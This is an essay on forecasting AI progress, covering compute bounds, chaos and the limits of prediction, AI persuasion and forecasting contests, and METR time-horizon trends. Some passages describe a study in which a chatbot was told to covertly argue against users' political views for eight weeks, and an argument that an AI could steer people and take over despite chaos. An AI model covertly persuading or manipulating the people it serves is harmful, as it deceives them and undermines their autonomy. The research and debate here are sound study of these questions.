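A *hard bound* on requirements is an amount that is certain to be enough if the stated assumptions hold. A *soft bound* is an amount that is probably enough, based on someone's judgement about uncertain inputs. Epoch describes the Direct Approach as a soft bound. Sempere, in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calls the method elegant and suggests presenting its output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed. The forecast holds only if the scaling law continues and the mathematical approximations cause little error. The estimate is an upper bound because a model can be competent even if it is easy to recognise as a model.

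A system can be much better at a task than at imitating the people who do it. For example, OpenAI's first proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis was unreadable, and any complexity theorist could have seen that a colleague hadn't written it, but it settled a question that no complexity theorist had settled.

Epoch made a rough allowance for this by moving every estimate two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 operations on a logarithmic scale, so a bound of 10^35 became an estimate of about 10^32. Epoch thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude above the true requirement if developers kept using similar models. But the two-sevenths fraction is a judgement, and it affects the forecast as much as many of the measured inputs do.

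*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) drew a different conclusion from the same mathematics. Liu assumed a slowdown of 10 and a judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1. Under these assumptions, GPT-4 would pass as human for about 150 words, and passing for the length of a 4,000-word scientific paper would take two billion times as much compute. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, the larger model would cost as much as the world produces in 200 years. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT, because a cheaper method would come first. An upper bound this high gives little guidance about when human-level AI will arrive.

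### How far the curve has to stretch

10^35 operations is more than 100 billion times the compute used to train Chinchilla. Under the formula, the training text would have to contain about 5 × 10^18 tokens, which is over three million times as many as Chinchilla's and far more than people have ever published. Sempere notes that the formula has four adjustable numbers besides the irreducible loss, and that its shape can also be adjusted. He expects most of the uncertainty to come from whether the scaling law continues to hold.

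The target loss is also very close to the floor, where errors in the formula matter most. The Direct Approach treats the fitted floor, E, as the entropy of human text, but the mathematics tests of Henighan and colleagues suggest that part of it can be model error. If 0.01 of the 1.69 nats were model error that scaling cannot remove, an ideal judge would never need more than about 176 tokens to tell the model's text from human text, and a judge 53 times slower would never need more than about 9,300. No amount of compute would then produce a model of this kind that went undetected for 21,000 tokens, so the formula would give no upper bound on the compute needed.

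The calculation also treats language as *stationary and ergodic*, which roughly means that any long enough sample shows the same patterns at the same rates, wherever it starts. Sempere accepts this as a reasonable approximation but wonders whether it fails for texts that contain new scientific discoveries. A more definite problem is that Chinchilla processed only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so its loss doesn't measure whether the end of a long paper is consistent with its beginning. A judge who remembers the first page can use contradictions that the scaling law doesn't account for.

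### What a slow judge overlooks

A larger slowdown factor lowers the bound, because a worse judge takes longer to recognise the model. At a required length of 21,000 tokens, changing from an ideal judge to one 53 times slower lowers the compute requirement from 10^46 operations to 10^35. But a worse judge also weakens the argument that a model must be competent if nobody can recognise it, because a proof can be wrong even if its reader doesn't notice the error.

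Suppose a model writes exactly as an expert would, except that one token in 1,000 begins a blunder that no expert would make. It puts a thousandth of its probability on these blunders, so its excess loss is about 0.001 nats per token. The medians allow 0.0044 nats, so a model could meet the target and still make about 90 blunders in a 21,000-token paper. A human judge would stop reading at the first obvious one, which contradicts the assumption of a constant slowdown.

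People who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it, so Sempere suspects that judges also make mistakes, sometimes counting evidence for one side when it favours the other. Sempere also questions the assumption that the judge stops just as confidence reaches the threshold. A usually convincing model might occasionally produce a clear sign, such as the malformed hands in AI-made pictures, that takes the judge's confidence well past 90% at once.

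The excess loss of real models may come mostly from tiny, harmless differences in word choice that readers miss, in which case a large slowdown would be reasonable. To test this, Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. The volunteers would earn more for being fast and for judging their own confidence accurately. Liu points out that nobody knows the exact probability that a person would write a given sentence, so nobody can calculate how an ideal judge would do. Liu suggests asking people to tell two language models apart instead, since the probabilities for both are known.

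Liu also roughly estimated the slowdown of human judges from the online game *Human or Not?*, in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after seeing about 30 to 50 tokens, which implies 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. If the scaling law held for GPT-4, an ideal judge would have received about 0.14 nats per token, so the players were 5 to 14 times slower. The game used several models, and Liu had a usable estimate of training compute for only one. Still, a slowdown of 10 instead of 53 would raise the training compute required for 21,000 tokens to about 10^40 operations.

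### What average loss can miss

Hoffmann and colleagues measured loss on general text, most of it from the internet. Epoch acknowledges that scientific writing may follow a different curve. A model could lower its average loss by learning more about sports reports and product reviews without getting any better at designing experiments, and a judge who reads only scientific papers would notice no improvement.

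A model that imitated scientific papers perfectly would still not be doing science. A paper that reports a new measurement contains numbers that nobody could have predicted exactly, and this uncertainty is part of the entropy of the text. A model can match the distribution of human-written papers by inventing plausible numbers. Even with unlimited time, a judge who sees only the text can't tell these numbers from real results, because both come from the same distribution. The assumption that imitation implies competence is therefore more convincing for chess, where the moves are the whole task, than for research that depends on observing the world.

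### Evolution as a bound

An older bound needs neither a judge nor a scaling curve. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate the compute that transformative AI would need with the algorithms of 2020. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a computer that repeated everything evolution did should produce it too. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra assumed an average of 10^21 animals with neurons alive at any time, each doing about as much computation as a nematode worm. That comes to about 10^25 operations per second. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since neurons first appeared, the total is

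10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

Cotra combined this *evolution anchor* with five others. Three start from a network that does about as much computation per second as the brain, and differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change in the network's behaviour helped. Cotra calls this amount the *horizon* and measures it in seconds of experience at human speed.

| Anchor | Median requirement | Weight |
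|---|---|---|
| Learning over one human lifetime | 10^28 operations | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Brain-sized computation, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

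The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six are far too low. Cotra said in the AXRP episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the combined estimate spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu presented their simpler method partly as a response to such a wide range, though the middle 80% of their own distribution spans about 18 orders of magnitude.

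The lifetime anchor also starts from something that happened, the computation a human brain does by the age of 32. At Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 operations per second, that comes to about 10^24 operations, the same figure that Forethought starts from. But this leaves out the compute evolution used, over a very long time, to find the structure a newborn brain already has. Cotra raised the estimate to 10^28, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor includes evolution's search for the brain's design, which makes it a much better candidate for an upper bound.

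This is still not a hard bound. The figure of 10^41 operations covers only the computation in animals' neurons and leaves out the world they evolved in, including its weather, food and predators. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects to its use as an upper bound for this reason, since a rich enough environment could take far more computation to simulate than the text or simple games used to train AI. Intelligence may also have evolved by luck. If it appears in only one out of a thousand evolutionary histories, a developer might need a thousand simulations, or 10^44 operations. People can observe only a history in which intelligence did appear, so one success is weak evidence about the odds.

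Adding the environment and many repeated attempts would make the bound more reliable but also looser, and nobody knows how large it would become. Changes to the count of neural operations matter less. For example, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* uses thermodynamics to arrive at 1.8 × 10^40 operations instead of 10^41. Cotra could have lowered the 10^41 figure on the grounds that engineers search more efficiently than evolution but, as a comment on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* points out, left it unchanged and treated it as a soft upper bound.

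The two upper bounds also apply to different kinds of system. The evolution argument applies to a developer who copies evolution, so it doesn't show that a language model trained with 10^41 operations would succeed. The Direct Approach applies to language models, but only if their loss keeps following the fitted curve.

### After the progress of 2025 and 2026

Cotra's forecast gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Cotra had been nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was closer to 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, the forecast had effective compute growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by about 10.7. Over five years,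 the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

Cotra had taken the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image recognition, and had warned that this was the least researched part of the model. Tom Davidson's revised version of the model gives a date of about 2030 when it uses the measured growth rates. The mistake therefore made the forecast date much less accurate, but it didn't affect the argument that repeating evolution would be enough, because that compute requirement was always stated in terms of 2020 algorithms.

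Much of the progress in 2025 and 2026 came from methods that the Direct Approach leaves out. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct proof or a working program, whether or not a person would have written it that way. It can therefore make a model more competent while making its writing easier to distinguish from a person's and raising its loss on human text. Models also improved by using more computation to answer each question. A formula that counts only training compute omits this, including all the computation that Anthropic's model used to find its 3-SAT algorithm.

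A method that reaches the same ability with less compute does not contradict an upper bound on the compute required, but it makes the bound more likely to be loose. A training run of 10^27 operations is eight orders of magnitude below the Direct Approach's median and fourteen below the evolution anchor. Three years of algorithmic progress at a factor of three a year would close less than one and a half of those eight orders of magnitude.

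A transformative system trained with 10^28 operations would be consistent with both bounds. Only training runs that used the full amount of compute and failed would be evidence against them, and nobody can afford such a run. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a cheaper test, which is to apply their method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare the predicted compute with what programs actually needed to master each game.

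## Does the unpredictability of the world limit what better learners can do?

In chess and Go, the rules determine exactly what each move does, so a program with more computing power can keep looking further ahead until it plays perfectly. By contrast, weather forecasters can't measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and because the atmosphere is *chaotic*, small errors grow exponentially. Once the errors are large enough, even an ideal learner can do no better than predict long-run averages, much as no model can get its loss below the entropy of a text.

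### How chaos limits a forecast

If errors grow at a steady rate, a forecast stays useful for

doubling time × log2(largest tolerable error / initial error)

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, an initial error of 1% reaches 100% after 2 × log2(100), or about 13.3 days. Instruments ten times more accurate would reduce the initial error to 0.1% and extend the forecast to 19.9 days, a gain of 6.6 days. Another tenfold improvement would add only another 6.6 days. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe this as a logarithmic return on better measurement. A cleverer forecaster can remove errors from the model but can't change how fast the remaining errors grow, because that rate is a property of the atmosphere.

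Uncertainty can grow much faster than this. In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, by the research group AI Impacts, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5^12, or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom becomes about 2.4 centimetres, as large as the disks. Nobody can launch a ball more precisely than the width of an atom, so nobody can predict where it will go after the twelfth bounce.

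Averages often remain predictable. A forecaster can't know whether it will rain in London on a given day next June, but can say how many wet days a typical June has. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems even the averages shift unpredictably.

The real atmosphere is harder to predict than the example with a two-day doubling time. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the larger features. Each improvement in the instruments therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, the total gain could never exceed eight days. Meteorologists used this kind of reasoning, together with computer simulations, to put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about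 two weeks.

### AI weather models and the two-week limit

Newer weather models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) tested how far ahead weather can be predicted by adjusting the starting conditions of GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 until each forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

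Nobody could have made those forecasts in advance, because the adjustments relied on the weather that the model was supposed to predict. The same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%, far less than GraphCast's, so many of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. In 2023 the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A model with that flaw would seem to have no limit even if the atmosphere has one. The experiment makes it less certain that the limit is exactly two weeks, but it doesn't show that there is no limit.

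### From the atmosphere to society

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to question the idea that a superintelligence would have almost unlimited power. They assume it could have any amount of computation and memory, as long as it obeys the laws of physics. It might still do little better than people at some tasks, either because people already do them almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because nobody can do them well. They suspect that human behaviour is partly unpredictable, because single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically. If a brain magnifies atomic-scale uncertainty into differences in behaviour, a superintelligence could not foresee everything a person would do, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder.

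They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, so their argument is only a conjecture when applied to people, though it is close to a proof for pinball.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners must fail because they can't gather the information an economy depends on. In a working paper described in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein argues that AI doesn't solve this problem. For instance, whether two people fall in love may depend on their childhoods and that morning's weather.

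Sunstein's main evidence is a contest in which 160 research teams used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. The teams had years of detailed survey data, but Sunstein says their models did "only slightly better" than chance. Because so many teams failed with so many methods, Sunstein is probably right that the problem was the data. By the data-processing inequality, no method can extract information that a survey doesn't contain. But that limit applies to predictions from one survey of a few thousand families. The contest didn't test how well a system could predict from the same families' bank records and messages.

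Sunstein concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even these outcomes, and that a well-trained AI might give accurate probabilities. The second concession matters more in practice because planners can often work from probabilities, as insurers do when they set premiums without knowing which drivers will crash.

### The claim that people are already near the limit

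The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that skilled people's error in such tasks is already close to the unavoidable minimum. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, counts both predictions among those that have proved false or soon will.

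### How persuasive AI is in a conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. They were not told which they were chatting with. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much more agreement rose after these conversations than after a neutral chat.

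| Persuader | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

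The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. Among people who answered again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable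 effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

These tasks only partly match the prediction. Supporting a different policy isn't acting against one's own interest, and for most people, giving a few pence to charity isn't either. The prediction also allowed the humans simple tools, whereas the experiments blocked copying and pasting. Since the AI's advantage depended on supplying claims quickly, a debater with a good library of prepared text might remove much of that advantage. The results still contradict the reasoning behind the prediction, at least for text conversations with strangers, because trained persuaders were well short of the maximum.

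### How much persuasion reaches people

When researchers set up a conversation, the persuader is guaranteed a hearing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, removed that guarantee. They built a chatbot like the commercial ones, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

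The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the users never saw it mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words against 212 in the open conversation. Users who heard at least one argument moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Users in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more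 likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be subtle and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might achieve more. Their experiment also had no human persuaders and asked nobody to act against their own interest, so it doesn't test the prediction directly. It does indicate that extra skill at persuasion does little good when people seldom discuss the subject.

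### Forecasters against machines

The most recent comparison of AI with expert forecasters comes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
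|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93% of the time. Human professionals took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

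In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The best AI system on the institute's benchmark was statistically indistinguishable from them, and it ranked above their median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, objects to this fixed human baseline in *Not So Fast*. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters add that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data matters more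 than judgement. The objections are reasonable, but they don't apply to the Metaculus contest, in which people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports a change of mind. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. Nobody yet knows how well it does on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

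Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, so parity with them doesn't refute the prediction. The scores so far are consistent with people being near the limit, in which case the bots should level off about where they are now, or far from it, in which case the bots should soon pass them.

### A proved ceiling and a guessed one

A common measure of forecasting, the *Brier score*, shows what a proof would require. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't, so lower is better. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

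p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an event has a true chance of 30%, a forecaster who says 50% gets an average Brier score of 0.25, and one who says 30% gets 0.21, where lower is better. No forecaster with the same information can do better than 0.21 on average. But nobody knows the true chance of an election result, and it depends on the information available. It is different for someone who has seen an unpublished poll, and so is the best achievable average score.

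People can calculate the limit for pinball from a measured growth rate and the size of an atom, but they have to guess the limit for world events from how hard it has been to improve on existing forecasts. Daniel Reeves, for example, co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets had errors only 3% smaller than a simple statistical model's for sport and 6% smaller for film takings. He takes this as a sign that there is little room for forecasts to improve.

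Alexander disagrees in another essay, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* Sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches uncertain, so sport is unusually hard to predict. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. The markets improved on that by about 0.04 in sport, while Metaculus professionals, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, improve on it by 0.13.

To guess how much further AI could go, Alexander used a scale on which those professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. Comparisons with past advances in forecasting and chess gave ceilings of 56, 65 and 85. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans. If a market gave an event a 50% chance and the event then happened, forecasters at those three ceilings would, on average, have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. The ceilings come from rough analogies, as Alexander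 says, but they show that even a large lead over human experts might look small on any one question.

The fact that experts are hard to beat is weak evidence that they are near a ceiling. Elite debaters might have seemed close to the limit of persuasion until an AI shifted opinions by two thirds more than they did. It would be better evidence if forecasting bots only matched people for several years while the models behind them kept improving at other tasks.

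### Steering what nobody can predict

Prediction is only one use of intelligence. A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* similarly wrote that control usually means avoiding situations that demand genius. Good pinball players, for example, catch the ball on a flipper and aim it away from the disks. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction but argues that an AI could still outsmart humanity and take over.

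An agent that can act repeatedly also needs much less precision. Predicting twelve bounces from the launch would take 12 × log2(5), or about 28 bits, of extra precision at the start, which means placing the ball to within the width of an atom. A player who could see the ball after every bounce and nudge it would need only about 2.3 bits of new information per bounce to keep it on course, because each nudge has to correct only the error added since the last one. Control theorists have proved that this rate, the logarithm of the growth factor, is the minimum for steering an unstable system. The total is still about 28 bits, but ordinary instruments can supply them a few at a time.

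Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system, because the effect of a small push grows along with the errors. In the 1980s NASA used small engine burns and the Moon's gravity to send an old spacecraft past a comet that wasn't part of its original mission. The coin toss, which Sunstein gives as an example of something AI can't predict, is also easy to control. The mathematician Persi Diaconis and colleagues built a machine that launches a coin so consistently that it always lands the same way up.

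The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments worked in a similar way. It didn't have to foresee what anyone would say, because it could read each reply before writing the next message. This weakens the suggestion that chaos in the brain would protect people from manipulation.

Steering also has limits, because the agent must be able to observe the system often enough and push it hard enough, and other people may push back. The chatbot that Velez and colleagues built had access to its users for eight weeks but rarely had a chance to influence them, and even its gentle attempts made some of them suspicious.

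## Are bounds or trends the better guide to where AI is going?

Forecasters have approached AI's future from below, by extending the improvement already measured in existing systems, and from above, by asking what no system could exceed. Genewein and colleagues, who use AIXI for the second approach, warn that superintelligence may be very different from what the trends suggest. Similarly, a trend fitted to the speed of steam locomotives would have predicted faster locomotives but not aeroplanes. AIXI's definition covers every kind of machine but doesn't predict when any of them will arrive, and Genewein and colleagues admit that the physical and logical limits they list don't easily settle whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing.

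A bound gives a maximum value. It fails if one of its assumptions is false, as happened with modems in the late 1990s, and it is useless if it is too loose, as Bekenstein's limit on storage is.

Extrapolating a trend gives a date, on the assumption that whatever caused past improvement will continue at the same rate. It fails when the cause changes or when the measure stops registering improvement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes an example of the second failure. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, when researchers introduced the test in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the 90% of human experts, and many later models scored in the high 80s. Progress on a graph of MMLU scores would seem to stop there, whether or not the models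 were still improving.

Errors in a trend also grow with time, whereas an upper bound that is wrong by a factor of five today will still be wrong by a factor of five in six years. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At fourfold, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They also cite two studies of the prices customers pay to reach a fixed benchmark score, one of which found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year and the other thirteenfold. At thirteenfold, the same job would cost about $200 in six years. Part of the faster fall came from price competition, which can't lower prices further once companies have given up their profit margins.

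### When a ceiling would stop a trend

A simple calculation combines the two methods. If a quantity can still grow by a factor R, and it grows by a fraction g each year, it will reach its ceiling after

years = ln R / ln(1 + g)

Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100, and Epoch AI found that the best chips improve by about 40% a year. At that rate, chips would reach the ceiling in about 16 years (ln 200 / ln 1.4), counting from the H100's launch in 2022. Today's best chips could still improve by a factor of about 70, which would take about 13 years and gives nearly the same date, around 2039. The table varies both the ceiling and the rate of improvement, using Ho and colleagues' range of 40 to 1,000 for the ceiling.

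| Possible improvement over the H100 | At 20% a year | At 40% a year | At 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times | 20 years | 11 years | 8 years |
| 200 times | 29 years | 16 years | 11 years |
| 1,000 times | 38 years | 21 years | 15 years |

When a trend will reach its ceiling depends more on the growth rate than on the ceiling's height. At 40% growth a year, a ceiling five times higher adds less than five years, while halving the rate to 20% adds about 13. A rough estimate of the ceiling is therefore often good enough, and even a very high ceiling can be only decades away. Landauer's limit, assuming 10,000 erased bits per operation, is nearly 9,000 times the efficiency of today's best chips, but growth of 40% a year would reach it in 27 years.

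The 40% trend would have to end by these dates if the ceiling is right and engineers keep using the same kind of chip. It could end much sooner, because improvements may get harder to find as chips approach the ceiling.

Energy efficiency is also only one part of AI progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which is the rounded-down product of a 1.5-fold annual gain in computation per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in spending and a threefold gain from better algorithms. Spending will probably reach its limit first. Sarma and colleagues report that large technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure in 2025. If that grew 2.5-fold every year, it would exceed the world's annual output, roughly $115 trillion, by about 2032. If the world would spend at most 5% of its output on AI, spending growth would have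 to slow by about 2028. Better hardware and algorithms alone would still raise effective compute about 4.5-fold a year.

The same calculation would have worked for the American space programme, which *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) uses to show how a trend can stop. NASA received 0.1% of federal spending when it began in 1958. Its funding grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, reaching about 4% of the budget by 1965. People who extended that trend could reasonably expect a Moon base and astronauts on Mars. But at the same rate, NASA would have needed the whole federal budget by about 1971, so the growth could last at most six more years. NASA's share of the budget fell by half within five years.

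### How well the trends have held

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time people needed. The model's *time horizon* is the time at which this curve gives a 50% success rate. From 2019 to early 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

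In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. If the seven-month doubling trend had continued, the best horizon would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) instead reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, measured on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On the old trend, models would have taken another 13 months to reach 27 hours.

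The acceleration had been visible for some time. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January 2026 and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023.

People who tried to improve on the trend have not clearly done better. Greenblatt, for example, had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Under those arguments, developers would scale up reinforcement learning and models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August, but progress was only somewhat faster than before.

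In January 2026, Cotra extended the trend and forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous best. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours, which is much closer to the original forecast than to the later guess. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks had changed and Cotra's guess was about the older kind.

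The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, also shows an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved on this index about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did in the previous year and a half, though the uncertainty is large, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. If the rate has doubled, a forecaster who kept to the old trend would miss half of each year's progress.

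METR thought AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. If so, the cause of the trend has changed, and its past rate is a poor guide to its future rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of the acceleration may also have come from developers moving computation into reinforcement learning, whose share of computation can't grow forever.

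### What the trend measures

By the time Cotra wrote, the old set of tasks was nearly saturated. It had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. The model's horizon could therefore have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Longer tasks wouldn't fully solve this, because most month-long projects are collections of shorter tasks. Cotra compares them to a school test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. If AI systems learned to divide projects well, a system that could complete 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any length. The horizon would then no longer be a useful measure of ability.

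The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If the human times were consistently off by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would move a forecast date by only about four months.

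A steady doubling time for AI time horizons doesn't mean that progress is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how the difficulty of a task for AI rises with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

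*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, on which an extra degree is the same amount of heating wherever one starts. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall may therefore reflect the choice of scale. This is a strong objection to statements about "intelligence" in general, but a weaker one to a forecast that AI will complete half of a certain set of 40-hour software tasks by a certain date, because people can check whether that happens.

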